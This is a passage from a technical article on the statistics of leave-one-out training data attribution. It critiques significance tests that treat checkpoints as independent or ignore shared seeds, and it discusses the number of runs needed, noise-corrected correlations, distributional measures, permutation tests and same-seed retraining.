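The size of the error follows from the variances. Even if all 2T losses are independent with variance σ², the variance of the difference between the two arm means is

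Var(μ̂) = σ²/T + σ²/T = 2σ²/T

The variance of the cross-differences, σ̂², estimates 2σ², and dividing it by T correctly estimates the variance of their mean. Dividing by T² instead makes that variance T times too small and the printed t statistic √T times too large, or about 7 times too large at T = 50.

A pair with no influence then counts as significant at the 0.05 level whenever the correct statistic exceeds 1.96/7.07 = 0.28 in absolute value, which happens about 78% of the time. In the ten-seed experiment with 50 checkpoints per arm, the printed formula gives t = 14 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. The same mean difference and spread gave p = 0.38 when the experimenter counted each run as one observation.

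Both divisors also fit poorly with the paper's description of noise. In that description, noise dominates when the standard deviation of the leave-one-out effect exceeds its average size, and attribution is useful when the standard deviation is much smaller. Neither condition depends on the sample size. With the ordinary divisor, the threshold is about 0.28σ̂, so a pair can count as "low-noise" when the noise is three and a half times as large as the influence. With the printed divisor, the threshold is about 0.04σ̂, and the noise can be 25 times as large.

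### When shared seeds hide the error

Counting checkpoints as independent and dividing by T² both make p-values too low. Sharing seeds has the opposite effect, because the cross-differences don't take into account which runs are matched. Matching multiplies the true variance of the mean difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the average losses of matched runs, but it does not reduce σ̂².

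These errors combine in a simple way. Let k be the true standard deviation of the t statistic for pairs with no influence, which should be close to 1. With the ordinary divisor,

k² = [1 + (m − 1)r] · (1 − ρ)

and the printed divisor multiplies this by T. At r = 0.9 and m = 5, the first two errors cancel when ρ is about 0.78. A test with both mistakes would then have about the right rate of false positives, by accident.

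The average p-value also depends on k. For a large sample, the p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable Z′ is larger in size than the observed t. If t = kZ, where Z is another standard normal variable, then the average p-value is the probability that |Z′| > k|Z|. Now plot Z′ and Z as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the condition holds when the angle between the point and the horizontal axis is less than arctan(1/k). The largest possible angle is π/2, so

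mean p = (2/π) · arctan(1/k)

The previous section used this formula with k = √(1 − ρ). The table gives calculated values for m = 5, T = 50, r = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9. The values in each row account only for the errors listed in that row.

| Errors in the test | k | Pairs with no influence at p ≤ 0.05 | Their mean p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Checkpoints counted as independent | 2.14 | 36% | 0.28 |
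| T² divisor | 7.07 | 78% | 0.09 |
| Matching ignored | 0.32 | Almost none | 0.80 |
| Checkpoints counted, matching ignored | 0.68 | 0.4% | 0.62 |
| All three | 4.80 | 68% | 0.13 |

The study's many mean p-values above 0.5 therefore imply that k was below 1 in those experiments.

Besides the shared seeds, a trend over the last five epochs could contribute. If the loss on a query keeps falling in every run, the losses within each arm vary more across checkpoints, which raises σ̂. But the trend cancels in the difference between the two arms' means.

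### Which divisor the experiments used

The published averages give a clue about whether the experiments used T². For CIFAR10 with varied initial weights, the mean p-value was 0.692, which corresponds to k = 0.53 if no pair has any influence. To produce that k with r = 0.9, matched runs would need to correlate at about 0.94 with the ordinary divisor and about 0.999 with the printed one.

The first figure is easier to believe. A correlation of 0.999 would mean that removing an image barely changed the differences between seeds over 30 epochs of training. That could happen, because 30 epochs on 500 images make only 480 updates, but it seems more likely that the calculation used the ordinary divisor. The T² may be a mistake in the printed formula.

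It remains unclear whether the code divides by T² or T. The paper links to the code, but its text describes the calculation only with the formula. If the code divides by T², the list of significant pairs is of little use, because most pairs with no influence could be on it. If it divides by T, the list could contain too many pairs or too few, depending on how much matched runs agree.

### Why more checkpoints lower the p-value

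To test how the number of checkpoints affects their results, Nguyen and colleagues kept the ten seeds and varied how many of the last five checkpoints they used from each run. They then averaged the leave-one-out p-values over all pairs. The mean p-value fell on both MNIST3 and CIFAR10 as they added checkpoints. They concluded that more samples increase stability and used all five checkpoints in the rest of the study.

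But p-values would fall in this way even if the influence were no steadier. If the final checkpoint of each run were saved five times under different file names, the copies would add no information, but a test that counted every file would have five times the sample size, and its t statistic would grow by a factor of about √5.

The next table repeats the ten-seed calculation with one to five checkpoints per run, again at r = 0.9. The last column gives the expected mean p-value for pairs with no influence when the test counts each checkpoint as an observation and the arms have separate seeds.

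| Checkpoints per run | p, counting checkpoints | p, counting runs | Mean p with no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Counting each checkpoint as an observation lowers p from 0.38 to 0.048, while counting each run as one leaves p almost unchanged. The values in the last column also fall, so the average p-value can decline even if no training example has any influence.

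Averaging several checkpoints from the same run is still useful because it smooths out jumps in the query loss from one epoch to the next. The benefit is larger when r is low. Averaging five checkpoints reduces the variance of a run's result by 40% at r = 0.5, compared with 8% at r = 0.9. However many checkpoints are averaged, the differences between runs remain.

A better check on stability would be to plot the mean influence divided by its standard deviation across seeds. Adding observations makes the estimate of that ratio more precise without systematically increasing it. The same concern applies to *f-INE*, which also uses checkpoints as samples.

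### Two results for one CIFAR10 experiment

The paper gives two mean p-values for what looks like the same experiment, leave-one-out retraining of the two-layer CNN on 500 CIFAR10 images with varied batch order. The value is 0.487 in the table comparing sources of randomness, which is labeled as pooling checkpoints with seeds. It is 0.623 in the table on model complexity, where the caption lists batch order as the only thing varied for CIFAR10 and doesn't mention pooled checkpoints. The appendix repeats 0.623 but labels it as pooled.

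The caption is probably right. If 0.623 comes from ten final checkpoints per arm and 0.487 from 50, the difference matches the decline that the checkpoint experiment found. The results for the attribution methods also fit, since their mean p-values are all higher in the version with 0.623. Gradient cosine, for example, has a mean of 0.314 in that version and 0.236 in the other.

If so, the two figures also give a rough idea of how dependent the checkpoints were. If we assume that no pair has any influence, the formula for the mean p-value gives k = 0.67 for the first figure and k = 1.04 for the second, which is 1.55 times as large. Independent checkpoints would leave k unchanged, and the earlier assumption of r = 0.9 would multiply it by 2.14 if ρ stayed the same. The actual dependence may therefore lie between these two cases. This is only suggestive, because real influence in some pairs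 would also lower the mean p-value as the sample grew.

The discrepancy affects the paper's comparison between sources of randomness. Varying the initial weights gave 0.692 on CIFAR10 with pooled checkpoints. Batch order appears to cause noticeably less noise than that if its figure is 0.487, but the gap is only 0.069 if its figure is 0.623. The vision transformer's CIFAR10 result, 0.777, has the same conflicting labels, so it is unclear whether it can be compared with the transformer's pooled result on MNIST3.

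Even when labelled correctly, the batch-order experiments answer a narrower question than those that vary the initial weights. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) argues that a run must include every random stage that the compared methods repeat, and that reusing one pre-trained checkpoint estimates a different quantity. By that standard, a batch-order experiment with ten shuffles samples the starting weights only once.

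### Sound tests for the same runs

The simplest remedy is to average the query's loss over each run's five checkpoints and use only these averages in the test, which leaves ten numbers per arm. If the arms have separate seeds, the experimenter can compare them with Welch's test. If they share seeds, as they do here, the experimenter subtracts the averages of matched runs and applies the paired t-test to the ten differences, with nine degrees of freedom. Krishnamachari also recommends one number per run as the usual starting point, and considers ten seeds a practical minimum and 30 comfortable.

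Applying this to the image classifiers would need no new training and could change which influences count as significant. Counting runs instead of checkpoints would raise many p-values, while accounting for the matching would lower others. If removing a training example raises the loss by a similar amount for every seed, its influence could go from clearly non-significant to clearly significant.

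A mixed model keeps all the checkpoints but includes the sources of their correlation. For arm a, seed s and checkpoint c, one can write the loss as

L(a, s, c) = α + βx(a) + u(s) + v(a, s) + e(a, s, c)

x(a) is 1 when the training example is left out and 0 when it is included, so β is the average leave-one-out effect. The term u(s) is the part of the loss that matched runs share, v(a, s) is the part particular to one run, and e(a, s, c) is the variation between that run's checkpoints.

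The term v(a, s) is easy to forget. Without it, the model accounts for shared seeds but treats the checkpoints within a run as independent, which repeats the original error. When every run has the same number of checkpoints, the full model normally gives the same test of β as the paired t-test on run averages. The full model is useful mainly because it can handle runs with different numbers of checkpoints.

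Another option is the bootstrap, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. The experimenter draws ten seeds at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each selected seed brings both of its matched runs and all of their checkpoints. The experimenter recalculates the mean difference, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Drawing individual checkpoints instead would treat those from the same run as independent and make the interval too narrow.

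With ten seeds, even the correct version of the bootstrap tends to give too narrow an interval. For roughly normal differences, the interval would be about 18% narrower than the paired t-test's. In the ten-seed experiment with ρ = 0.9, it would run from about 0.007 to 0.033 instead of 0.004 to 0.036. Krishnamachari stresses that the bootstrap assumes a representative sample, and ten seeds may easily miss an unusual but important training outcome.

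Researchers who compare classifiers have a similar problem, because repeated random splits of one dataset produce overlapping training sets. scikit-learn's *Statistical comparison of models using grid search* uses Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test, which increases the variance estimate to account for the overlap. That correction depends on the sizes of the training and test sets, so it doesn't apply to checkpoints. Averaging over the checkpoints within each run is simpler and easier to justify.

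## Hundreds of seeds and the number of models a test needs

If each run counts as one observation, ten seeds give only ten observations per arm. That is enough to detect a large influence, but most single training examples probably have a small one. The leave-one-out experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* used 500 seeds, and the predicted effects matched the measured ones well only when the averages covered hundreds of seeds.

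### Four removed examples and 500 seeds

The model was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, with three hidden layers of 128 units. It learned to predict the strength of concrete from eight inputs, such as cement content, on the public UCI Concrete dataset. Each run made 580 updates on batches of 32 training examples. The experimenters recorded the model's output on one query instead of the loss.

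They trained 500 models on the full data, each with its own seed. They then chose four training examples and, for each one, trained 500 models on the data without it, for a total of 2,500 runs. The retrained models' seeds were independent of the full-data models' seeds.

The experiment tested unrolled differentiation, an attribution method. It calculates how each training step would change if the example counted slightly less, and carries those changes through to the final weights. For each full-data model, it predicts the output the model would have given if trained without the example.

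Predictions for individual models had almost no correlation with the retrained outputs. The outputs varied widely between seeds, and their distributions looked nearly the same whichever example was left out. But the means of these distributions differed slightly, and the correlation between the predicted and true means approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds.

This result comes from four removed examples and one query. With only four points and normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction would occur by chance 10% of the time (this calculation is not in the paper). The experiment is good evidence that a signal can be detected above the noise on this small network, but it gives little indication of how many runs another model would need.

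### Noisy or broken

Earlier studies found correlations near zero between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, and some researchers concluded that the methods fail to predict the effect of removing one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large training set barely changes the distribution of trained models, so detecting the change takes many training runs. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that an attribution method is wrong.

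*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* takes a similar view. It accepts the average leave-one-out effect as the true target but warns that a stable estimate may need an extremely large number of samples. Sindlinger and colleagues question whether leave-one-out should be a target at all, partly because it is sensitive to retraining noise.

Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for low-noise pairs, which seems to conflict with the more optimistic reading. The number of runs explains part of this apparent conflict. If removing an example raises the average loss by 0.2 standard deviations of retraining noise, Welch's test with 10 runs per arm and separate seeds would detect the effect about 7% of the time, so the pair would usually look too noisy to use. With 500 runs per arm, the detection rate would be about 88%.

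The rest of the conflict is about what the attribution is for. If the losses are normally distributed, a model trained without this example would have a higher loss than a model trained with it only about 56% of the time. That is a good reason to ignore such a pair when explaining one particular model's prediction, but the pair may still matter to someone choosing training data or checking whether an attribution method predicts average effects.

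### How many runs a test needs

The required number of runs follows from the standard error. Let δ be the true average leave-one-out effect and σ the standard deviation of the loss across runs in each arm. With n runs per arm and separate seeds, the difference between the arm means has standard error σ√(2/n).

For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. It varies around δ, and a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. To get 80% power, δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

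δ = 2.80 · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 · 2.80² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7(σ/δ)²

In the invented ten-seed experiment, the difference was 0.02 and the standard deviation was 0.05. If 0.02 is the true effect, the test needs 15.7 × 2.5² ≈ 98 runs per arm, nearly ten times as many as the experiment had. Using the t-distribution instead of the normal one adds about one run per arm. The table shows the same calculation for other effects.

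| Effect relative to noise, δ/σ | Runs per arm | Chance that a run without the example has the higher loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 98 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 392 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 53% |

Because the ratio is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. With 500 runs per arm, the smallest effect a test can detect with 80% power is about 0.18σ.

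The formula depends on σ, which a small pilot experiment estimates imprecisely. With ten runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from about 0.76 to 1.48 times the estimate. The required number of runs per arm, 98 in the example, could therefore be anywhere from about 56 to 215.

Estimating δ from the pilot is even riskier, especially if the pilot result was significant. With ten runs per arm and σ = 0.05, a difference must exceed about 0.047 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.02, any significant result in the right direction is more than twice as large, and a follow-up experiment sized to detect that difference would have far too few runs.

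False positives also occur with few seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, discuss this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They compared two algorithms with five seeds each. Welch's test gave p = 0.031 and a bootstrap interval excluded zero, although the two algorithms performed the same.

The number of runs grows quickly if the experimenter wants to test every training example. Nguyen and colleagues used 5,010 runs for their 500 CIFAR10 images. Detecting effects of 0.1σ for all 500 would take 1,570 runs on each of 501 training sets, or about 787,000. Every test reuses the full-data runs, so the total is smallest when the full training set gets √500 ≈ 22 times as many runs as each reduced one. This design needs about 18,300 runs on the full data and 820 without each image, or 428,000 in total. Sharing seeds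 between the full and reduced training sets can reduce the number further if matched runs are highly correlated.

### How noise lowers measured agreement

Retraining noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. The standard check retrains models on random subsets of the training data and correlates their outputs with the method's predictions. Vary and colleagues calculate how much the noise lowers this correlation.

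For a given query, the output of a model trained on subset S is F(S) + ε, where F(S) is the average output over seeds and ε is retraining noise. Let σ_F² be the variance of F(S) across subsets and σ_ε² the variance of the noise. If the outputs of R independent seeds are averaged for each subset, the averages have variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.

The noise has mean zero and is independent of the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and noise increases only the standard deviation of the outputs. With λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², this gives

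observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Retraining on more subsets makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this shrinkage, so the estimate still converges to a value that is too low. Vary and colleagues trace the formula to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on measurement error.

The measurements of λ used three large collections of retrained models. The first consists of image classifiers trained on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 runs. The other two used 400 random halves with 20 seeds each, for BERT on the question-answering task QNLI and for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The next table applies the formula to the median ratios given earlier. Each factor is the highest correlation that a perfect attribution method could be expected to reach.

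| Task | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10 with one seed per subset, a perfect method would score about 0.48, and a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.24. Even with five seeds, which is common practice, noise removes nearly a quarter of the correlation. In the same check on the two language models, noise removes little of it. Scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare unless researchers correct for noise.

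The published score uses rank correlation, while the formula is for ordinary correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one to the other by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. The two correlations differed by at most about 0.02 in their experiments, so the table would be almost the same for rank correlation.

### Correcting for the noise

Averaging more seeds reduces the shrinkage, but with a fixed number of runs it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. Their method needs at least two seeds per subset:

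1. For each subset, calculate the variance of the output across its R seeds.
2. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate σ_ε².
3. Calculate the variance of the seed-averaged outputs across subsets, and subtract σ_ε²/R from it. The result estimates σ_F².
4. Recalculate the correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

As an invented example, suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 across subsets and the noise variance is 3.4. Subtracting 3.4/2 = 1.7 leaves a signal variance of 1.0. An observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0) = 0.49.

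On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds without it. The same idea can reproduce the usual five-seed score, including its shrinkage, to keep new results comparable with older ones. Used this way, two seeds per subset matched the accuracy of five with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings.

The correction's advantage also grows with the number of runs, N. Vary and colleagues prove that the error of plain averaging shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/3) if the experimenter chooses the number of seeds well, and that the corrected error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2). At these rates, halving the error takes eight times as many runs with plain averaging and four times as many with the correction.

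### From random subsets to single examples

These values of λ describe subsets that each lack half of the training data, so they understate the noise ratio for a single example.

A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how large the difference could be. It assumes that the noise stays about the same and that the effects of individual examples add up. Each of the N examples has a one-half chance of being in a given subset, so it contributes one quarter of its squared effect, measured from the average effect, to the variance. The signal variance across subsets is then about N/4 times the variance of single effects, so the noise ratio for single examples is about λN/4. The table treats one standard deviation of the single effects as typical.

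| Task | Training examples | Noise relative to a typical single effect, σ/δ | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 207 | 670,000 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 49 | 37,000 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 21 | 7,100 |

The WikiText-2 subsets shared seeds, and Vary and colleagues removed the noise common to all subsets before estimating λ. The WikiText-2 row therefore applies to arms with shared seeds, and separate seeds would take more runs. The calculation suggests that testing typical single examples is infeasible on these tasks, though effects don't add up exactly in a neural network, and some examples, such as near-copies of the query, probably matter much more than a typical one.

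The concrete experiment gives a smaller ratio, as one would expect from a smaller training set. If unrolled differentiation predicted the mean effects perfectly and without noise, a correlation of 0.9 at 500 seeds would imply

λ = 500 × (1/0.9² − 1) ≈ 117

The noise would then be about 11 times as large as a typical difference between the four effects, and the correlation with one seed would be about 0.09. This is consistent with the near-zero correlation for individual models. Detecting one typical effect would take about 1,800 runs per arm, more than three times as many as the experiment used. A correlation can still appear with fewer runs because it can combine several effects that are each too small to be significant.

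Earlier evidence also suggests high ratios. Two independent, equally noisy measurements of the same effects correlate at 1/(1 + λ). Karthikeyan and Søgaard's correlations between two initialisations, 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on CoMNIST, would imply ratios of about 22 and 124. Another of their MNIST comparisons gave a correlation of 0.238, which implies a ratio of only about 3, so the ratio can vary widely even on one dataset.

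The two-seed correction doesn't solve this problem. When noise dominates, the estimated signal variance is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers and can come out negative. The basic method then returns a correlation of zero. Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance in their experiments. This limit leaves some shrinkage whenever λ/R exceeds 3. With λ = 117, avoiding that shrinkage would take at least 39 seeds for each removed example.

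### From equal means to equal distributions

So far, "no influence" has meant that the average loss or output is the same in both arms. An example can also change how much the model's behaviour varies from run to run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore defines influence as a difference between two distributions, one for models trained with the example and one for models trained without it. The difference can be a change in the mean or variance, or a distance between the whole distributions.

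The paper recommends the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. For two arms with n runs each, one sorts the outputs in each arm and matches the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. If a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the sorted outputs, the distance is

W₂ = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎)²]

Suppose three runs with the example have losses of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and three runs without it have losses of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. Both means are 0.50, so a t-test gives t = 0. But the variance is 25 times as large without the example, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.065. For two normal distributions, the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so the distance can be above zero even when the means are equal.

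The paper gives such a case from a synthetic task in which networks fit a curve to points with one input and one output. The training point x₃₀ caused the largest shift in the mean output at the query, but x₃₁ caused the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing x₃₁ moved the mean only modestly but made the retrained networks disagree much more, perhaps because no other point constrained the curve near the query. The experimenters also used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

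The choice of measure can change which data count as most influential. The experimenters drew 20 random subsets, each missing 10% of the training data, and trained 50 models on each. They ranked the subsets by the size of the change in the mean, by Wasserstein distance and by change in variance, and compared the top tenth of each ranking. On Concrete, the ranking by mean shared 47% of its top tenth with the Wasserstein ranking and 8% with the variance ranking. On MNIST, the shares were 54% and 11%.

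Two random rankings would share 10% of their top subsets on average, so the mean and variance rankings agreed no better than chance at the top. On Concrete, the full rankings also agreed little better than chance. Subsets moved a total of 129.7 places between the mean and variance rankings, compared with an expected 133 for random rankings, but only 27.4 places between the mean and Wasserstein rankings.

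Noise could explain part of the disagreement. A variance estimated from 50 normally distributed runs has a standard error of about 20%. If removing a tenth of the data usually changes the variance by less than that, the variance ranking is largely random. The top tenth of 20 subsets is also only two subsets. The true rankings may therefore differ less than the measured ones. The overlaps also don't directly measure the effect of removing single examples.

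Changes in spread also take many runs to detect. For normally distributed outputs, a test for equal variances needs about 66 runs per arm to detect a doubling of the variance with 80% power, and about 865 to detect a 10% increase in the standard deviation.

A null hypothesis of equal distributions covers every kind of influence on the query's output, but researchers learn less about what changed when they reject it. Colas and colleagues advise against using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common test of equal distributions, to compare reinforcement learning algorithms because it can't show which algorithm is better. Likewise, researchers can't tell from a significant Wasserstein distance whether the training example helped or hurt.

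### A permutation test over runs

Retraining noise alone produces some Wasserstein distance between the arms. A permutation test uses the runs to estimate how much, without assuming a normal distribution.

Suppose each arm has n runs with separate seeds. The experimenter calculates the distance between the arms, then pools all 2n outputs and divides them into two groups of n in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions, including the original one, with a distance at least as large as the one observed. The null hypothesis is that all the observations are independent and come from the same distribution (Phipson and Smyth, 2010, *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*). If so, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, and every division is equally likely.

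The number of ways to divide the runs between the two arms sets a lower limit on p. Six runs can be divided between two arms of three in 20 ways. Swapping the arms leaves a two-sided measure unchanged, so at least two of the 20 divisions always tie for the largest value. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, however far apart the arms are.

| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
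|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

A t-test has no such limit. If three runs with the example have losses of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 and three without it have losses of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, Welch's test gives p of about 0.00025, while the permutation test gives 0.1. The t-test's smaller value depends on the losses being normally distributed, which six runs are too few to check.

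Four runs per arm make a significant result possible, but they don't make it likely. An effect of 0.4σ still takes roughly 100 runs per arm to detect reliably. With that many runs, nobody can go through every division, so the experimenter draws m of them at random. If b of these give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

With 999 random divisions, p can't be lower than 0.001. Researchers often use b/m instead, which can give a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero and pass any correction for multiple tests. Testing thousands of training examples this way would produce the same kind of false positives. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that (b+1)/(m+1) is exact if the random divisions are all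 effectively different from one another and from the original. If divisions can repeat, the p-value is slightly too high, which makes false positives less likely.

As with the bootstrap, all the checkpoints from one run must stay together when the experimenter shuffles the labels.

If the full-data arm is much larger and the output varies more without the example, a permutation test on the difference in means can reject too often even when the means are equal. The rejection is valid as a test of equal distributions, but it doesn't show that the average changed.

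When the arms share seeds, the experimenter may swap labels only between two runs with the same seed. With five seeds, there are 2⁵ = 32 arrangements and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six seeds.

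## Shared seeds and the influence within one particular run

The run counts in the previous section mostly assume separate seeds. Fewer runs may be enough with shared seeds, and the leave-one-out experiment in *LoRIF* relies on this. LoRIF is a form of influence functions that compresses the stored gradients to suit large models. The experiment checks LoRIF's attribution scores against retraining.

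### Fifty removed examples and 50 shared seeds

The training set was 1,024 text sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the queries were 487 blocks of held-out text. Before calculating any attribution scores, the experimenters randomly chose which 50 examples to remove. Each of the 2,550 runs (51 for each of 50 seeds) trained GPT-2 for three epochs in batches of eight, a total of 384 updates.

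The experimenters gave all runs with the same seed the same initial weights and batches. They also turned off dropout, which randomly switches off units, and required deterministic operations.

Deleting an example from an ordered list normally moves every later example forward by one place, which changes all the later batches in that epoch. The experimenters avoided this by leaving a gap, so the batch that contained the example shrank from eight examples to seven and the other batches stayed the same. As a result, only three of the 384 updates, one per epoch, used different data.

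The gap can also change how much the other seven examples count. If the training program averages the loss over each batch, as is usual, each of them counts for 1/7 of the update instead of 1/8. The batch gradient then changes by (ḡ − g(z))/8, where ḡ is the mean gradient of the other seven. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave the removed image a weight of zero, which changes the gradient by −g(z)/8 if the program still divides by the full batch size. The same example can have different effects under the two rules.

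For each of the 24,350 pairs, the experimenters averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds. For each query, they ranked the 50 removed examples by this average and compared the ranking with one based on attribution scores averaged over the 50 full-data models. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) for LoRIF and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores its gradients with less compression.

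These intervals come from resampling the queries, so they leave out uncertainty from the choice of seeds and removed examples. All the queries share the same 50 seeds and 50 removed examples, and a different set of either could shift every correlation at once. The experiment doesn't test whether any single pair has a significant effect, but a paired t-test on the 50 differences for each pair could detect an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations of those differences with 80% power.

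For a given query, all 50 effects subtract the same average full-data loss, so the full-data losses don't affect the measured ranking. Sharing seeds still helps, because a seed that raises the loss for all 50 reduced training sets doesn't change the ranking either. Correlating the effects from 25 of the seeds with those from the other 25 would show how much retraining noise remains in the rankings.

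A second experiment removed groups of examples from the full set of 232,585 text blocks, using 10 queries and three shared seeds. Removing the 128 highest-ranked blocks raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.87 for LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 for LoGRA's, and the interval for the difference included zero. Removing the top quarter raised it by 13.1 and 12.7, and the interval excluded zero. The runs were less closely matched in this experiment because removing blocks also reduced the number of updates. With three shared seeds, a permutation test that swaps labels within seeds can't give a p-value below 0.25, so the top-quarter result depends on treating the queries as the observations.

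### When matched runs drift apart

Matching seeds helps only if the effect of a small change in the data stays small during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* tested this on CIFAR-10 by multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 and training with the same seed. After 128 epochs, the predictions of the altered and unaltered networks differed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect, and removing an example from that batch is one such change.

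These percentages imply a rough correlation, though this calculation is not in the paper. If matched runs' predictions correlate at ρ, matching multiplies the expected disagreement by 1 − ρ. For the long runs, ρ = 1 − 5.14/5.19, or about 0.01. For short runs, the disagreement was 7.0–7.5% with the same seed and about 8.5% with different seeds, so ρ was between 0.12 and 0.18. The correlation between losses could differ, since a loss can change without changing the predicted class.

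Some models diverge much less. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 24 training runs of an image generator that diverged only because of rounding differences between GPUs. Their scores on FID, a standard measure of image quality, had a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. The ratio of the variances implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the scores of runs that share all their seeds. However, FID summarises many images, so the loss on one query might vary more.

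Rounding is also a smaller disturbance than a missing example. When only the data order varied, the standard deviation was 0.221, which implies a correlation of about 0.75. Most of those runs had nearly identical scores, but a few scored much worse. Such outliers are a problem for the paired t-test because one diverged run can greatly increase the estimated noise.

When an example first appears probably matters too. Kwok and colleagues found that a perturbation after 0.5% of training caused much less divergence than one at the start. Half of the examples appear within the first 0.5% of a 100-epoch run, but only one in 200 does in a one-epoch run, which is common for large language models. Shared seeds should therefore work better for short runs on large datasets, although this reasoning needs a direct test that removes single examples.

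Pre-trained weights usually make runs more stable, but more pre-training doesn't always help. On two language tasks, runs that started from the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training diverged the most after a perturbation.

With shared seeds, the number of seeds needed for 80% power is

n ≈ 15.7(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)²

where δ is again the average effect and σ the standard deviation of the loss in each arm. The table applies this formula to the correlations above. The t-distribution adds a few seeds to the smallest numbers.

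| Correlation ρ | Similar case | Seeds for δ/σ = 0.2 | Seeds for δ/σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Image generator, rounding only | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | Worked example with ten seeds | 39 | 157 |
| 0.75 | Image generator, new data order | 98 | 392 |
| 0.15 | Short CIFAR-10 training | 334 | 1,330 |
| 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 128 epochs | 389 | 1,550 |
| 0 | Separate seeds | 392 | 1,570 |

Sharing seeds does little harm even when it fails to make the paired runs match, because the paired test is valid at any correlation. But if tests with separate seeds all reuse one very large set of runs trained on the full data, sharing seeds saves runs only when the correlation ρ is above about 0.5. Separate seeds also work with enough runs, as in the concrete-strength experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

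### The effect in one particular model

The tests so far treat the seed as noise and average over it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) argue in *MAGIC* that people often want to know about the model they actually have. If it gives a strange answer, they may want to know how that same model would have answered without a certain training example, but retraining with new seeds produces different models.

Suppose an attribution method predicts that a model's output will be f̂, and the actual output after retraining is f. The expected squared error has two parts:

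E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can reduce the first part, but the second is retraining noise, which no method can predict from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this noise by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. If the hardware also rounds the same way each time, retraining once without the example gives the example's exact effect in that run. The p-values discussed so far then don't apply, because there is no retraining noise to test against.

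MAGIC, their attribution method, predicts this effect without retraining. It gives each training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is removed. It then calculates the metagradient, the list of rates at which the query's loss changes as each of these weights changes. The predicted effect of removing example i is

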